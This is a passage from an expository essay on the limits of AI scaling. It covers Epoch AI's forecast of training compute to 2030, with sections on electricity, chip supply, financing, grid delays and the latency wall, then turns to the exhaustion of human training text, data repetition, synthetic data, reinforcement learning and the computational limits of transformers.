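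The audits leave out claims of impossibility, so most people know such claims from anecdotes, which are a biased sample. Mistakes make good stories, so writers retell them more often than correct claims, such as patent examiners' rejections of perpetual-motion machines. Suppose experts declare 100 things impossible and are right about 80 of them. If writers retell 10 of the 20 mistakes but only 2 of the 80 correct claims, a reader will conclude that such claims are wrong five times out of six, when the true figure is one in five.

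Some of the stories are also exaggerated, including the popular claim that experts failed to see what computers would become. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho tested this claim in 2004 by reading what people had published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964. According to their abstract, which the IT History Society reproduces, it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change our lives.

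Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works cite forecasts that now look prescient, while skeptics cite embarrassing ones. To avoid this kind of selection when measuring how often declared limits hold, someone would have to choose a set of documents, extract every claim of a limit, and only then look up what happened. The semiconductor roadmaps, which flagged unsolved requirements, would be a good place to start.

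## Electricity, chips and money for AI computing

Few of the forecasts in those audits came with a reason that anyone could later check. Epoch AI published a forecast with checkable reasons in August 2024. Developers had been increasing training compute about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would prevent this.

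The researchers considered four constraints: electric power, chips, training data, and the unavoidable delays inside a large computer. For each, they estimated how much would be available by 2030, how much of it one developer could get for a single training run, and how large a run that would allow. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each a range and sampled from the ranges many times.

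| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays (the "latency wall") | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

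An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, the leading AI chip at the time. The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the constraint most likely to limit training first, followed by chips. The range for data is wide mainly because nobody knew how well images and video could substitute for text.

### How a run 5,000 times larger needs 200 times the power

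The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW).

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Llama's, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would do about four times as much work per watt by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the work per watt again. Training would also last about three times as long as Llama's 72 days, which spreads the work over more time. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The run would then need 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200, times Llama's power, which is roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

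Only the first of these changes can continue for long. The move to 8-bit numbers can happen only once, and very long runs aren't worthwhile because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI has since estimated that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this source of growth may end after 2027. If runs had stayed at 72 days, the 2030 run would need 17 GW instead of 6 GW.

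To see whether 6 GW would be available, the study estimated the capacity of all American data centres. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put North American capacity at about 36 GW at the end of 2023 and 48 GW a year later. Epoch AI checked this against electricity use. American data centres consumed a little over 20 GW on average, and they typically draw 40 to 60% of their rated capacity, which implies a capacity of 33 to 50 GW, consistent with SemiAnalysis's figures.

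If capacity grew by 15% a year from 40 GW, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The study assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which comes to 8 GW.

### What companies had built by late 2026

The largest AI site operating in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,037 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. That was already within the study's range for a single site in 2030. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.7 GW, including cooling, in mid-2028. A company would then need to slightly more than double that capacity in under two years to have 6 GW at one site by early 2030. The capacity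 of the largest site has been growing faster than that, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer could also split the training run between sites.

The study's figure of 30 GW for all American AI in 2030 now looks too low. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 GW each by the end of 2026, together at least a third of the 30 GW. The study had deliberately assumed that suppliers would build no more than utilities and independent analysts were already predicting, and they did not foresee the boom.

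Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so these are harder to check. The largest publicly known run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI), which was ahead of schedule. Training compute has to grow only about threefold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

The hardware for larger training runs exists. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, about 200 times what GPT-4 used. The site with the most computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s (Epoch AI). At 30% of their peak speed, its chips would also perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. New Carlisle uses more power than Colossus 2 but has less computing capacity because its chips perform fewer operations per watt.

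Chip supply looks less limiting than it did in 2024. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. But that total tripled in 2025, and the computing power of new chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if sales stopped growing after 2026, the world would have about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would need 13% of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply for all its research, products and training.

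### Waiting for the grid

Before a new power plant can connect to the American grid, the grid operator studies how it would affect the flow of electricity, which lines or transformers need upgrading, and who should pay. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's survey of plants waiting to connect, gives 22 months for plants built in 2008, 36 for 2015 and 55 for 2024. The 2024 edition put the wait at nearly five years for plants built in 2023.

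These are waits for power plants, not data centres, to connect to the grid, and they cover only plants that companies went on to build. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that developers had applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association.

At the end of 2024, the queues for grid connection held 2,290 GW of proposed generation and storage, nearly twice the combined capacity of all existing US power plants. Gillett concludes that the US has enough energy but too few grid connections. He blames rules under which applications are handled in order of arrival, regardless of the projects' value, and customers get no credit for being willing to supply their own power for short periods. Because a grid must be able to meet peak demand, it needs fewer upgrades to serve a data centre that switches to its own generators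 during peak hours.

Federal reforms that took effect in most regions in 2024 require developers to pay larger deposits and grid operators to study projects in groups. The queues shrank by 10% in 2025, and several regions approved a record amount of capacity. The wait for completed plants still rose to more than five years, but a plant that opened in 2025 after a five-year wait had applied in 2020, under the old rules. The effect of the new rules on waiting times won't be fully visible until around 2030.

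Other parts of the system also have lead times. Epoch AI's 2024 study gave about ten years for a long-distance transmission line and up to two years for delivery of a large transformer. Gas plants take less than two years to build, and developers have rushed to propose them. Gas capacity in the queues rose by 72% in 2024 and 86% in 2025. Only a few companies make the large turbines these plants need, so the rush is likely to lengthen the wait for turbines.

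Generating power on site avoids some of these queues. Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit it to 300 MW. In Memphis, xAI installed its first Colossus computer in a disused factory and powered it partly with gas turbines on the site. The project took 122 days, while one of that size usually takes one to two years.

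Electricity is a bottleneck much more because of the time it takes to deliver than because of its price, and companies can afford to pay extra to get it sooner. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. The power plants and their fuel would have added about 20% to the cost of the hardware, and the study expected this to reach 40% by 2030.

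### Packaging, then memory

Making an AI chip requires three main things that are hard to obtain. *Logic dies* are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. *High-bandwidth memory* is a stack of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. *Advanced packaging* joins the two on a shared base. TSMC makes most of the world's leading logic chips and does nearly all of this packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

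In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of the types of packaging and memory their chips need, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic (Epoch AI). If AI companies want more logic, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for existing production lines. Packaging and memory have almost no other buyers to outbid, so further growth requires new factories.

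The 2024 study correctly identified packaging and memory as the immediate constraints. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 (Epoch AI). TSMC had planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 to about 35,000 wafers a month during 2024, and it kept expanding afterwards. Memory then became a larger part of the problem. Its share of chip designers' spending on components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% (Epoch AI). This shift is only indirect evidence of a memory shortage, since newer chips also contain more memory.

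Logic chips would become the constraint if AI kept growing until it used most of TSMC's advanced production. That would be slower to fix, because installing more machines in an existing chip plant takes about two years, much of it spent waiting for ASML to deliver them, and building a new plant takes four or five.

### Who pays

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion (The Information). At that price, a 6 GW site would cost $300 billion. The 2025 follow-up to the 2024 study projected a cost of about $200 billion for the computers behind the largest model of 2030 (Epoch AI). It listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

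Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide in 2026. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4%. In June, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that rate.

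AI developers depend even more on other people's money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic paid for one large expansion. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips or lease them to someone else. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. A similar arrangement raised another $15.2 billion for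 five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

Anthropic had announced the plan when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and investors lent nearly $50 billion for it. The article concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The lending is good evidence that money was available in early 2026, but weaker evidence that investors trusted AI developers to repay it. Only $4.5 billion of the chip loan had no guarantee, and those lenders wanted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google, which can't guarantee an unlimited amount and would both be hurt if demand for AI chips collapsed. Telecommunications suppliers also financed their customers before the fibre glut.

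The Information describes capital as the emerging bottleneck in an article introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Rental prices suggest that money was not the binding constraint in the spring of 2026. The hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. If money had been the binding constraint, some chips should have gone unrented because nobody could afford them, and prices would have fallen.

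Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

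It is too early to see how the fall will affect computing capacity, because lenders had already committed money to many of the sites that will open in 2027. If the fall makes borrowing harder, it will first affect projects that would have started in 2027, most of which would have opened in 2029.

### Will longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would slow down soon, because larger investments take longer to build:

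| What the developer has to arrange | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

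Each tenfold increase in scale takes roughly a year longer than the one before. The article assumes that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once but will fund one stage, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. A company planning three stages, each ten times larger than the last, would finish in three years if every stage took a year. It would need six if the stages took one, two and three years. By this reasoning, a developer on course to own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware in about 2030 would get there in about 2035.

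A longer lead time delays the second stage only if the company waits for the first to finish before ordering it. If the company doesn't wait, a longer lead time only means that it has to order earlier. So far companies have tended not to wait. Anthropic committed $50 billion when its annual revenue was less than $10 billion.

Lead times have also turned out shorter than the article expected. It cited a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 GW that Meta is building, but the November 2026 estimate is that the site will reach 1.6 GW in 2028. A gigawatt site now takes about two years to build. The article mentioned Colossus as a sign that companies could build faster, and said the effect on growth might be half as large as its central estimate.

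The sites under construction suggest a milder slowdown. Growth from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 2,263 MW in mid-2028 would mean doubling about every 16 months, compared with every ten months until now. Companies may still announce a larger site or speed up an existing one, but a gigawatt site takes two years to build, so most that could open by mid-2028 should already be visible.

A stronger argument for a slowdown is that two growth rates can't both continue. Training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing capacity has grown only about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Training compute could grow faster than the total because the largest run of 2025 used only about 2.5% of it. If runs stop getting longer, that share will almost double every year and reach 37% after four years. OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise grown faster than the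 industry by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers expand the supply.

Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power every year, so to keep computing power growing fourfold annually, companies would have to multiply their spending by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend more than $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

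AI computing would still grow during a slowdown of this kind. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would add a trillion dollars' worth of better chips every year. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP does not require growth as fast as the recent rate, so it could still happen on time after growth has slowed.

### The latency wall

The remaining constraint in the 2024 study is that some steps in training a model have to happen one after another, and each takes a minimum amount of time. If a run has too many of these steps, it can't finish within a year, no matter how many chips it uses.

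A developer divides the training text into batches. The chips process one batch, work out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, make the adjustment, and start on the next. Batches can't overlap, because each one begins with the numbers that the last one produced. A model is also built in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The calculation passes through all of them in order and then back again in reverse. This gives

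shortest training time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × time per layer

Each layer involves four successive multiplications of large grids of numbers, or eight over the two passes. Epoch AI estimated that each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to run and 9.2 to share the results among the eight chips in a server, a total of 13.7. Eight multiplications therefore take about 110 microseconds per layer, which the study rounded up to 120.

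A larger batch can speed up training because thousands of chips can work on different parts of it at once, but the extra chips save very little time beyond the *critical batch size*. Each adjustment to the model is an average over the batch, so a larger batch makes the adjustment more accurate and the model needs fewer of them. Beyond the critical size, the average is already so accurate that doubling the batch hardly improves it, and the model needs almost as many adjustments as before. The study used a batch of 60 million tokens, reportedly the same size as GPT-4's.

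With these figures, the largest model a developer could train in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it requires 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, which leaves a tenth of a second for each batch. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough for about 850 layers. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

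A run that large would need far more chips than fit in one server, and messages between servers are slower. In the study's example of 300 million H100s, this raises the minimum time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger models may be able to use larger batches, which would raise the limit again. Allowing for these uncertainties, the study's final range is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

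The bottom of that range is 15 times larger than the training run expected for 2030. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach the bottom of the range less than two years after 2030 and the top about four years after.

Developers can change most of the terms in the formula. They choose the number of layers, and researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from finished models with little loss of quality. Nobody has shown, though, that a large model could be trained without those layers from the start. Developers can also put more chips in each server or connect servers directly instead of through several levels of switches. Meta rewrote the communication software for Llama 3.1 and says this saved tens of microseconds. The critical batch size is harder to change because it depends on how much the training examples differ, but better training methods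 might raise it.

The speed of light is still far from being the obstacle inside a data centre. The study allows 50 microseconds for one multiplication and the exchange of its results between servers, and in that time light travels ten kilometres through glass fibre. The latency wall is therefore a limit of design. A fundamental limit lies further off, because the steps have to happen in order as long as each adjustment depends on the last, and no signal between chips can travel faster than light.

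Spreading a training run across the country brings it closer to the fundamental limit set by signal delay. In the study's scenario, data centres sit on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, and a signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around it. The sites have to exchange results once per batch, which takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. In 300 days they could complete about 240 million batches, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Hollow-core fibre would shorten the exchange to about 75 milliseconds. After that, the developer could save time only by moving the sites closer together or having them exchange results less often.

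## Training data: the forecast exhaustion of human text

AI companies can get more chips and electricity more easily than they can get more human writing. Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. Since 2022 forecasters have warned that developers would soon use up the available high-quality text.

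The warning followed from an experiment that year at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla performed better, as Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues recount in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). The DeepMind researchers summarised many such runs in a formula for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

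loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the part of language that no model can predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. A larger model trained on the same text improves only the second term, so the third soon dominates. The two exponents came out almost equal, which means a developer should increase parameters and text in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

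tokens = √(compute × 20 ÷ 6)

A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs ten times the text.

### Two forecasts

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text. They counted books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages as high-quality text, and estimated that about 9 trillion words of it existed. The largest training dataset already contained 2 trillion words. Datasets were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock by 4 or 5%, so the researchers expected developers to use up the high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

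They revised the forecast in 2024:

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | about 10 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (100–1,000 trillion) |
| Growth of datasets | more than 50% a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | 2023–2025 (90% interval) | 2026–2032 (80% interval) |

The estimate rose about 30-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two reasons, neither of which is that people had written more. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They had also found that they could train a model on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

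The dates also depend on how much text developers use per parameter. Many train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, they will use up the available text about a year earlier.

Finding more text helps little while demand grows this fast. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also badly violate people's privacy. They also calculated that 10 million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

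In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of their forecast from that year, Villalobos and colleagues called its assumption of unchanged trends unrealistic. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The date forecast in 2022 has passed without a visible shortage, and the range forecast in 2024 has only just begun. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the largest datasets should have reached 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about right, since *Slowdown After 2028* gives 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. But in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported slightly more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026)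 gives 17 trillion for Trinity Large, an American model.

The leading American laboratories don't publish the size of their datasets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By the square-root formula, such a run needs at most 18 trillion tokens. The true number may be higher, because many current models are *sparse*, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements indicating that a very sparse model needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter. At the same compute, this raises the requirement by a factor of √6, to about 45 trillion.

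These datasets are much smaller than 300 trillion tokens, but that figure includes repeated training on the same text. Without the repetition, the stock is perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and a dataset of 40 trillion distinct tokens would contain between a quarter and two thirds of it.

OpenAI's published figures show that gains from pretraining have grown. They should have shrunk if datasets stopped growing because good text was already scarce, as a defender of the forecast could argue. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes the figures as evidence against a plateau. However, OpenAI measured this loss on its own computer code, so the figures are weak evidence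 of how well its models predict other kinds of text.

Text is already scarce in many languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the web, and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese has a similar share of the usable stock, 300 trillion tokens include about 4 trillion in Chinese. For Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, one large web collection yields only about 100 million tokens after filtering (Muennighoff and colleagues). AI companies are also looking beyond the web and have bought used books in orders of up to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

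### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how useful repeated text is for training. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion unique tokens once, and an identical model on a quarter of those tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

Their formula assumes that each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

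effective text = unique text × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats ÷ 15))]

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1× |
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 16 | 10.5× |
| 40 | 14.9× |
| Unlimited | 16× |

This formula implies that repeating data can become useless but never harmful. Later experiments found that too much repetition does harm the model, because it starts to memorise its training text instead of learning general patterns. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each further pass over the data does more damage than the last.

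In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that text read a second time is worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text falls to half after four or five passes at around 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300, so repetition is more useful to developers who train small models on a lot of text. But when they kept the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who run out of text and build larger models instead can therefore usefully repeat it fewer times.

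Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied the situation that the forecasts predict, with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse. Strengthening *weight decay*, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, helped. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions also helped. Three small models together did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

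Together, the changes matched the standard method with 5.17 times less text. In a separate test on mathematical text, training on 4 billion tokens gave better results than the standard method got from 73 billion. One small model trained to imitate eight of the models kept 83% of the gain, so the final product doesn't have to run them all.

The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale, since 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the stock that developers are forecast to exhaust. The figure of 5.17 also comes from comparing estimated limits at unlimited compute. Even if the result holds at full scale, a 5.17-fold saving would offset less than two years of dataset growth at 2.4-fold a year.

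Some claimed gains in data efficiency have also shrunk under closer testing. *Diffusion* language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, had seemed much better than ordinary models at learning from scarce text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this advantage but found that it largely disappeared when both kinds of model were trained with strong weight decay. Hiding words at random still helped ordinary models, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

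### Better text, images and video

Filtering shrinks the stock of text but makes it more useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the benefit by combining public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for leading models.

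Material other than prose can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a fixed amount of prose could have about the same effect as doubling the prose, even on tests that involved no programming.

It is less clear what images and video can replace. Epoch AI counts an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, so 300 trillion tokens would take more than 300,000 years of continuous video. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that existing images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage. Developers do use them, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, according to an article copied on traeai. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes a test in which Kimi's developers found that including images early in pretraining helped the model. That is a reason to include images,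 but it doesn't show that a model can learn history or law from them when the text runs out.

### Text written by models

Models can write any amount of text. OpenAI's alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. This text can make up for a shortage of human text only if other models can learn from it.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that training on model output makes models worse, an effect they called *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first and the output then drifts towards the average, as The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) summarises. Suppose an unusual expression occurs in one document in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 documents using it at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents will have no examples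 of it to learn from, and neither will any later model trained only on the second one's output.

The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this happens because each generation's output replaces the earlier data. If developers instead add model output to the original human text, every new model can still learn the unusual expression. They proved for a simple statistical model that errors keep growing when data are replaced but stay below a fixed limit when data accumulate.

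The two results are compatible, and developers' situation is closer to the second because they still have the text they collected before chatbots existed and can choose what to add. But adding model output carelessly could waste compute. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so human text is probably growing more slowly than the web. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of its training data, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

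Avoiding collapse also falls far short of replacing human text. The best results come from model output that stays close to real documents. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes models trained to turn human documents into new and faithful training text, and concludes that grounding in human documents is essential. Kim and colleagues even improved a model by training a copy of it partly on the original's output. Such text contains no new facts about the world, but it probably helps because current models learn a fact more reliably when they see it in many forms. Rewriting can therefore help a model learn more from a document, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

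### Learning by trial

A model can go beyond its training text if it gets feedback on its answers from a source other than human authors. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics, programming and games suit this method because answers are easy to check. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself.

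The method works well with few examples. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a study in which training on 1,000 worked solutions brought ordinary models close to the performance of those trained with reinforcement learning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when models learn from long worked solutions, repeating a small set works better than collecting more.

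The fact that so few examples are enough suggests that the ability was already there. A 2025 study from Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This can happen if, for example, the original model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero.

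| Average chance of solving a problem | One attempt | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

In this case, training has made the model ten times more useful to someone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve at all. *Slowdown After 2028* warned that if this pattern held, the original model's abilities would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

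The study is weak support for a lasting limit. A model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach a correct answer by luck, and the training lasted only 150 to 450 steps. The distinction between new and existing abilities also blurs in longer tasks. If a solution needs three steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 73% of the time. The full solution was practically out of reach before training, even though the model could already do each step occasionally.

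Later evidence shows how much reinforcement learning can add without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores don't show whether o3 gained new abilities, because drawing out existing ones would also raise its score. Anthropic evidently regards reinforcement learning as a partial substitute for pretraining. When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories agree on a limit for pretraining loss, Anthropic warned that they would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning.

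The stock of human text is finite, which fundamentally limits how much a model can learn from fresh human writing. Whether it also limits capability depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own problems and check the answers, so a shortage of text looks like a bottleneck that more compute can largely remove. In small languages, and in subjects where answers are hard to check, developers have to repeat existing text, rewrite it, and rely on whatever carries over from other fields. Experiments so far suggest that these methods can stretch the stock severalfold, but not that they can replace it.

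## Claims that language models had reached a limit

A shortage of text would limit what models can learn. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that language models cannot do certain kinds of reasoning, however much text and computing power they get. They have based this claim on mathematical proofs, experiments in which models failed, and signs that progress was slowing.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

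Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on every token at once, and then outputs one token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve some simple problems once the input is long enough, even with ideal parameters. These problems include working out whether a route connects two points in a network and keeping track of something that changes step by step.

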